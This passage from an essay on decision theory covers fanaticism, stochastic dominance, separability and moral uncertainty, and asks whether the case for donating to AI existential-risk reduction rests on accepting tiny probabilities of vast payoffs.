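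Beckstead and Thomas are willing to accept modest violations of separability, and object only to the dramatic ones that follow from timidity. Russell replies that if separability is false as a general principle, we should also be much less confident in our judgments about particular cases.

### The Indology argument

Wilkinson's original paper uses Background Independence, which is weaker than full separability because it covers only backgrounds of known value. Under this principle, adding the same certain value to every outcome of two prospects never changes which is better. Without it, a choice today could depend on what actually happened in ancient Egypt. But anyone who accepts it and still denies fanaticism has another problem.

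Suppose someone holds that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives is never better than saving one life for sure, however many lives it might save. They are also unsure how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained, since archaeologists still have much to learn about it. That value is part of the total value of the world, even though their choice cannot affect it.

Let v be the sure gain, V the gain that the gamble gives with probability ε, and B the value of the background, which is independent of the gamble. Take any level u of total value. The sure gain lifts the total to u only if B falls short of u by no more than v. The gamble does so if it pays off and B falls short by no more than V. The gamble is therefore at least as likely to reach every level if, for every u,

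ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u) ≥ P(u − v ≤ B < u)

If the left side is also greater for some u, the gamble is better by stochastic dominance.

A Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, can meet this condition. Suppose the gamble would save ten million lives, and B has a Cauchy distribution with half its probability within a million lives of the middle value. The sure life has about a 32 in 100 million chance of lifting the total to that middle value, and the gamble has about a 47 in 100 million chance. The gamble is also more likely to lift the total to any other given level. A normal distribution would not work, because its lower tail thins out so quickly that, at extremely low levels, the sure life would cover almost any shortfall.

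So the gamble is better while the value of the Indus Valley civilisation is uncertain. But if archaeologists established that value, Background Independence would imply that the gamble is no better than the sure life, whatever the value turned out to be. The person already knows this, yet must keep ranking the gamble higher until somebody does the research. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

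Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly the required shape. If so, stochastic dominance already favours many gambles with probabilities as low as one in a billion, so rejecting fanaticism makes less practical difference than one might expect.

### Reflection principles

The Indology argument relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one prospect would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, then it is not better now. Russell proves that this principle, though it sounds reasonable, refutes fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance. The premises of the Indology argument therefore contradict each other.

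The proof uses two independent gambles of the generalised St. Petersburg kind. Fanaticism implies that each is better than any prize either could yield. The second gamble has slightly larger prizes, so it is better than the first by stochastic dominance. But if someone learns the second gamble's prize before the first is played, they will find it is finite, and so worse than the first gamble. Because this holds for every prize the second could yield, Negative Reflection implies that the second gamble is not better than the first, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

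So fanatics also have preferences that they know they would lose if they learned more. They cannot dismiss this case just because it has infinitely many possible outcomes, since the background in the Indology argument does too.

The weaker Sure Thing Principle allows similar reasoning, but only when the question has finitely many possible answers. Russell shows that this principle, Background Independence and a few further assumptions still imply fanaticism about gains or fanaticism about losses.

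For example, let the utility of n happy lives be −2^−n. This has a ceiling of zero, so it avoids fanaticism about gains. Adding one life to every outcome halves every utility and leaves all rankings unchanged, as Background Independence requires. But if negative values of n stand for unhappy lives, ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024, twenty have a utility of −1,048,576, and utility has no floor. Someone with this utility function would accept any certain, finite loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough loss.

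### A narrower separability principle

In the later paper, Wilkinson accepts that full separability fails and proposes a replacement that applies only if the background is probabilistically independent of both prospects, so that learning how either prospect turned out gives no information about the background. What happened in ancient Egypt is normally independent of our choices today in this way. The new principle does not apply to Russell's counterexample, because W, X and Y depend on the same flips.

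The three-state table also fails the test, but the Cauchy background passes it. With that background, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure gain. The new principle implies that the gamble is also better without the background, so fanaticism follows. Wilkinson finds no contradiction between fanaticism and these premises.

The repair needs a motivation that does not equally support full separability. An infinite version of the Sure Thing Principle, though a natural choice, conflicts with fanaticism in the same way as Negative Reflection, so Wilkinson proposes the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle". It applies only if each answer to a question leaves the same two prospects, with all their outcomes moved up or down by the same amount. In that case, if one prospect is at least as good as the other given every answer, it is at least as good overall. Learning the value of ancient Egypt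 shifts outcomes in this way, but learning the outcome of a St. Petersburg gamble does not, because it replaces the gamble with a fixed prize.

This reasonably answers the charge of inconsistency, but the new premises are much stronger than they look. Wilkinson acknowledges that separability for independent backgrounds, together with stochastic dominance, implies almost every verdict of expected value theory. For instance, they imply that a coin toss between 201 lives and none is better than 100 lives for sure. People who reject expected value theory because they think caution is reasonable will reject these premises for the same reason, so the argument loses much of the advantage of starting from weaker principles.

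The argument from the Same-But-Shifted principle also assumes that the sure gain and the gamble are comparable, meaning that one must be at least as good as the other. The principle implies that if the sure gain is at least as good as the gamble, it remains so when we add the background. By stochastic dominance it does not remain so, so the sure gain is not at least as good as the gamble. Given comparability, it follows that the gamble is better. But someone who thinks that neither is better and that they are not equally good can accept both principles and still deny fanaticism.

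### A permissive view

Tarsney takes a position of this kind when he recommends the gaps in preferences mentioned earlier. He treats fanaticism as the claim that rationality requires people to prefer a long shot when its prize is large enough, and anti-fanaticism as the claim that rationality requires them to prefer some sure goods to any such long shot. Both claims can be false, in which case rationality permits the donor in Dyson's Wager either to buy the bednets or to fund the research.

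Someone with gaps in their preferences can avoid the cycle that a person who always rejects long shots falls into. In the earlier example with three equally likely states, suppose they start with only a preference for (4, 4, 4) over (3, 3, 3). They may trade (4, 4, 4) for (1, 5, 5), and then that for (2, 2, 6), treating each choice as a new preference. They now rank (2, 2, 6) at least as high as (4, 4, 4), and therefore above (3, 3, 3), so they refuse the last trade. With a million states, they could choose the sure improvement 999,999 times before they had to refuse a trade to stay consistent.

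Russell calls this kind of rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because on this view a person who takes the long shot makes no mistake. Tarsney's only reason for preferring the permissive view to fanaticism is that fanaticism is so counterintuitive, and Tarsney does not try to answer the arguments for fanaticism.

Gaps also conflict with Negative Reflection. In Russell's example, neither a wilderness hike nor a moving one-person show is better than the other, even if one of them comes with a free sticker. One ticket gives the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. A second ticket gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first ticket is better by stochastic dominance, since it offers the same odds of the same experiences, plus a possible sticker. But once the coin has landed, the first ticket is not better, whichever side is up.

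Anyone who allows gaps must therefore give up Negative Reflection, but this makes the Indology problem easier to accept. They prefer the gamble while the background is uncertain, and would have no preference if they learned the background's value. Taking the gamble would still be permissible, so they would have no reason to regret it.

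## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on recklessness?

In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that the future could contain so many lives that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. Russell notes that, on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, lowering this risk by 1 in 10^24 does more good than directly saving 100,000 lives. But the effort would almost certainly achieve nothing, so giving up 100,000 lives for it looks fanatical. People face real choices of this kind, which Russell finds puzzling and troubling. For example, money that could prevent thousands of cases of malaria could instead be spent on very slightly reducing the risk of an extreme catastrophe from AI, pandemics or climate change.

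Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, uses the same reasoning in a new mugging. A stranger in a pub says that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable within two years. The brewery that makes one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint could save humanity. The listener, a descendant of Pascal who maximises expected utility, is almost certain that this is a lie, but buying the pint may still have the higher expected utility because the whole future is at stake. The stranger adds that the stakes for humanity's future will put the listener in the same position at every waking moment, because an expected utility maximiser must always ask which action is least likely to cause extinction.

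Kosonen accepts that the £2 would do more good at an organisation that works on existential risk. This gives the listener a reason not to buy the pint, but it doesn't address the suspicion that such organisations rely on the same argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that Pascal's mugging is not really relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". That is a good reply if the objection is about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but it doesn't settle whether a donor has more than a tiny chance of preventing one.

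### Three probabilities

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is the largest of the relevant probabilities and the most disputed. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considers current models low-risk. Older estimates vary widely. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10. In a 2018 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome at any time was 5 percent.

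Sceptics doubt the arguments behind such numbers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI fail, then poverty, global health and climate change may deserve more attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a different argument, which does not depend on the risk being small. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty. We already have other reasons to reduce that frailty, so there would be little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios, though the paper considers this last step debatable.

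Nobody can derive these estimates from a long record of similar events. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that risk management often has to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgment. This justifies using rough estimates but does not show which one is right.

A second probability is the chance that a whole field or government programme prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. It cannot be higher than the chance of the catastrophe, and it may be much lower if the problem is very hard or would be solved anyway. The chance that one donor or worker makes the difference is lower still, usually by several orders of magnitude.

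Tarsney compares the donor with a voter. A candidate has some middling chance of winning even without any one person's vote, and the vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, humanity has some chance of surviving whatever the donor does, and a good donation raises it a little.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the risk of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points, and every dollar contributes equally. A gift of $1,000 is a millionth of the budget, so it lowers the risk by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that is eight lives in expectation. Kosonen uses an estimate from 2020 that bednets save a life from malaria for a little over $4,000, so the same gift spent on bednets would save about a quarter of a life.

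The donor will almost certainly make no difference, but the case for giving does not depend on recklessness, because recklessness is a claim about every probability above zero, however small. Someone can accept odds of one in a billion when eight billion lives are at stake and still refuse odds of one in a googol for any payoff. People often make sacrifices that will probably be pointless. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday because she might have COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to construct a view that undermines mainstream work on the long-term future without also undermining the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors.

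A theory with bounded utility can favour the gift too. Suppose utility depends on how many people are alive, and each extra person adds no more utility than the one before. Then the total utility of eight billion people is at least eight billion times what the last person adds. So a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone is worth at least eight times as much as saving one more person for sure, however low the bound is. Tarsney makes the related point that if humanity will probably survive and flourish, saving one more life would most likely improve a world whose utility is already near the bound, so a bounded theory may prefer even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

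Theories that ignore small probabilities differ on whether the donor's gift counts. Tarsney pointed out that tail discounting gives full weight to small changes in middling probabilities, so it counts the gift if the risk of everyone's death is 10 percent. Kosonen adds that even a very unlikely extinction can fall outside the tails if there is a reasonable chance of something worse, such as a future full of suffering.

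Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) argues that tail discounting misses part of what people object to in fanaticism. Suppose a charity will certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 1 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^27 lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But if there is also an unrelated 1 percent chance that 10^27 lives will exist anyway, tail discounting favours the research, even though the research is no more likely to succeed. Barrett is more attracted to "difference-making discounting", which first subtracts whatever would have happened anyway and then ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference.

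Barrett concludes that the arguments for fanaticism give us little reason to abandon moderate views, because they either affect only some of those views or raise equally serious problems for fanatics. The paper does not apply this conclusion to AI, but its preferred rule can be applied to the worked example. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the donor's one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference is too small to count, but the programme's one-in-a-thousand chance does count. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, both chances count.

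### If every donor stays at home

A million donors giving $1,000 each would pay for the whole programme. If each donor ignores their own chance of making a difference, the programme gets no money, even if they all agree it is worth funding.

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen defends longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and considers three ways that ignoring small probabilities might undermine it. Existential risks might be too unlikely to count, the future might be too small once we leave out improbable scenarios such as space settlement, or each person's chance of making a difference might be negligible. Kosonen finds the last of these objections the strongest.

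The reply uses the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, but each has only a tiny chance of hitting it, and firing has a small downside. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits Earth, although enough attempts would very probably have stopped it. Someone who ignores small probabilities can avoid this result by asking whether the group has a reasonable chance of success. But by the same test, donors should not ignore the small chance that their gifts to AI safety make a difference. Kosonen concludes that discounting small probabilities either fails to undermine longtermism or has implausible results in cases like the asteroid.

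This test also separates AI safety from the original mugging. If a googolplex of people paid Bostrom's mugger, the chance that any of them would get the reward would still be tiny, because every payment depends on whether the same mugger has magical powers. The asteroid defences have separate chances of success, so more attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds. AI safety work lies between the two. Different projects can fail for different reasons, but they may all fail together if the problem is insoluble.

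Kosonen acknowledges that the group test has difficulties. It must specify whose choices count, and people often have no idea how many others face similar choices. It also violates separability, because what a person should do can depend on the choices of people in distant galaxies. But without a test of this kind, each operator should not try to stop the asteroid under Barrett's preferred rule.

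### When only future people carry the case

Some advocates assume a smaller effect than the invented programme has. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), put the risk of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction at 0.1 percent or more over the next century. They suppose that $1 billion would remove at least 1 percent of that risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000.

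The table compares this with two invented alternatives. In one, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and the programme again removes 1 percent of it. In the other, the programme from the worked example is a trillion times less effective. The last column gives the number of lives that must be at stake for $1,000 spent on the programme to do as much expected good as $1,000 spent on bednets.

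| Assumption | Risk reduction from $1 billion | Risk reduction from $1,000 | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 250 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 25 billion |
| Sceptic's figures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00008 | 25 trillion |
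| Worked example, a trillion times weaker | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^21 | 8 × 10^−12 | 2.5 × 10^20 |

With the cautious figures, the gift is not better than bednets if we count only people alive today, but it is if we also count a few centuries of their descendants. Kosonen calculates that an expected future of about 265 years is enough, even without space settlement or digital minds. For the sceptic, the gift is better only if the future is longer, equivalent to 11 billion people living on Earth for about 180,000 years. Some estimates of humanity's lifespan are longer than this and others are shorter.

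The last row requires more future lives than Earth could support. If 11 billion people lived here for the billion years before Earth becomes uninhabitable, there would be about 1.4 × 10^17 lives, less than a thousandth of the number needed. Only space settlement or digital minds could supply the rest. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24 future lives, which would make the $1,000 gift worth 1,000 lives in expectation. Bostrom's later estimate of at least 10^52 lives would make the gift worth vastly more, even if that estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being correct.

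This version of the case does resemble Pascal's mugging. Expected value theory with no ceiling strongly favours the gift, but a bounded theory rejects it if the whole future is worth less than 2.5 × 10^20 times as much as one life saved today. Difference-making discounting ignores the donor's chance of making a difference under any of the thresholds that Buffon, Condorcet and Monton suggested. Under Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, it also ignores the programme's chance, which is one in a quadrillion. Kokotajlo uses the same figure when warning that it would be naive to put such a small chance of preventing extinction above everything else when there is so much disagreement about tiny probabilities.

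Even here, a donor could accept a chance of 1 in 10^21 without accepting every smaller one. But such a low cutoff is hard to defend without appealing to a general principle, and unbounded expected value is the obvious candidate. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers another cutoff, based on the stochastic dominance argument that Wilkinson cites. Tarsney cautiously estimates that the argument works for changes in probability well above one in a billion. In the worked example, the programme's change is easily large enough and the single donor's is borderline. Changes of around 10^−30 are far too small.

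A high estimate of risk can also weaken the argument from vast future populations. In a simple model that Kosonen takes from Ord and David Thorstad, every century has the same value v and the same risk r of ending in catastrophe. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds only f × v. Even making this century completely safe would add only one century's worth of value, because later centuries would remain just as dangerous.

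The cautious case can still hold. If r is one in six, $1,000 still saves about 0.8 lives in expectation on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, over three times as many as it would if spent on bednets. But the model rules out anything like 10^24 expected lives. Reaching a figure that large requires assuming that the present is unusually dangerous and that humanity will be much safer afterwards, which Thorstad doubts.

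### Work that might backfire

Efforts to make AI safer might also make a catastrophe more likely, for example by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. Tarsney mentions a more general version of this worry, which is that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one.

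One can reply that only the difference between the two chances matters. A gift with a three-in-a-billion chance of preventing everyone's death and a two-in-a-billion chance of causing it still reduces the risk by a net one in a billion, as in the worked example. People trying to reduce a risk also seem more likely to reduce it than to raise it. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it is weaker for AI than for asteroid detection, because the same research can make an AI system both safer and more capable.

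If a gift has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and a substantial chance of preventing one, difference-making discounting no longer justifies ignoring it. The gift has a large chance of making an enormous difference, and only the gap between its chances of doing good and harm is small. The objection therefore weakens confident estimates of what a gift achieves more than it weakens the decision to count small effects. It is most serious in the last row of the table, because nobody can judge whether a project's net effect is to raise or lower the risk by 1 in 10^21.

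### Uncertainty about recklessness itself

Someone who rejects recklessness may still think it has a small chance of being correct. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on a popular approach to moral uncertainty, this is enough to make the person's own preferences reckless. Their argument has three assumptions:

1. Every moral theory that the person finds at all credible ranks prospects by expected utility, each with its own utility function.
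2. The person's preferences also follow expected utility.
3. If every one of these theories ranks A at least as high as B, so does the person. If one of them also ranks A strictly higher, the person prefers A.

A theorem that John Harsanyi proved for combining the preferences of different people then implies that the person's utility function u is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

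u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight is positive. If any theory's utility function has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so the person is reckless.

For example, suppose one theory has a utility function b that always lies between 0 and 1, while another simply counts happy lives. Someone who gives the second theory a weight of one in a trillion has the utility function u(n) = b(n) + n/10^12. A billion lives for sure then have a utility of at most 1.001, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^25 lives has an expected utility of at least 10, so this person prefers the gamble. With a smaller weight, they would still take such a gamble, but only for a larger payoff. They could be nearly certain that timidity is correct and still fund the weakest programme in the table, if enough future lives depended on it.

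*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion less formally. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that value has a ceiling. It seems better to get 10 billion units of value if there is no ceiling than 50,000 units if there is one. But if there is no ceiling, a fanatic would prefer a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value to the 10 billion units. By transitivity, the one-in-a-googol chance is also better than the 50,000 units. Michael O'Connor objected in a comment that value can't be counted like apples and that different theories need not share a scale. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument requires only that some outcomes on one theory be clearly better than some outcomes on another. Beckstead and Thomas's proof is harder to resist because it doesn't require even these comparisons between theories.

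Their proof has limits. The third assumption is most plausible when facts about the world are independent of which moral theory is correct. The theories must also broadly agree that larger payoffs are better, or a theory on which extra lives are bad could cancel out one on which they are good. The first assumption excludes tail discounting and other theories that do not rank prospects by expected utility.

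Another response is to change how we combine the theories. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord proposed rescaling theories that lack a common unit so that the values each assigns to the available options have the same variance. This stops a theory from dominating merely because it uses enormous numbers. But it can give as much influence to a theory on which the choice hardly matters as to one on which it matters immensely. One could also put a ceiling on the combined utility function, but people may be uncertain whether that is right, and the same problem can then arise when they weigh the views for and against a ceiling.

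Beckstead and Thomas mention two approaches that reject the framework altogether. Brian Weatherson suggests that there may be no interesting rules about how people should respond to moral uncertainty. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend "My Favourite Theory", which tells people to follow whichever theory they find most credible. This prevents a slight suspicion that recklessness is correct from determining what they should do. But it may also require them to ignore a theory they find almost as credible as their favourite, even when the options differ greatly according to that theory and very little according to their favourite.
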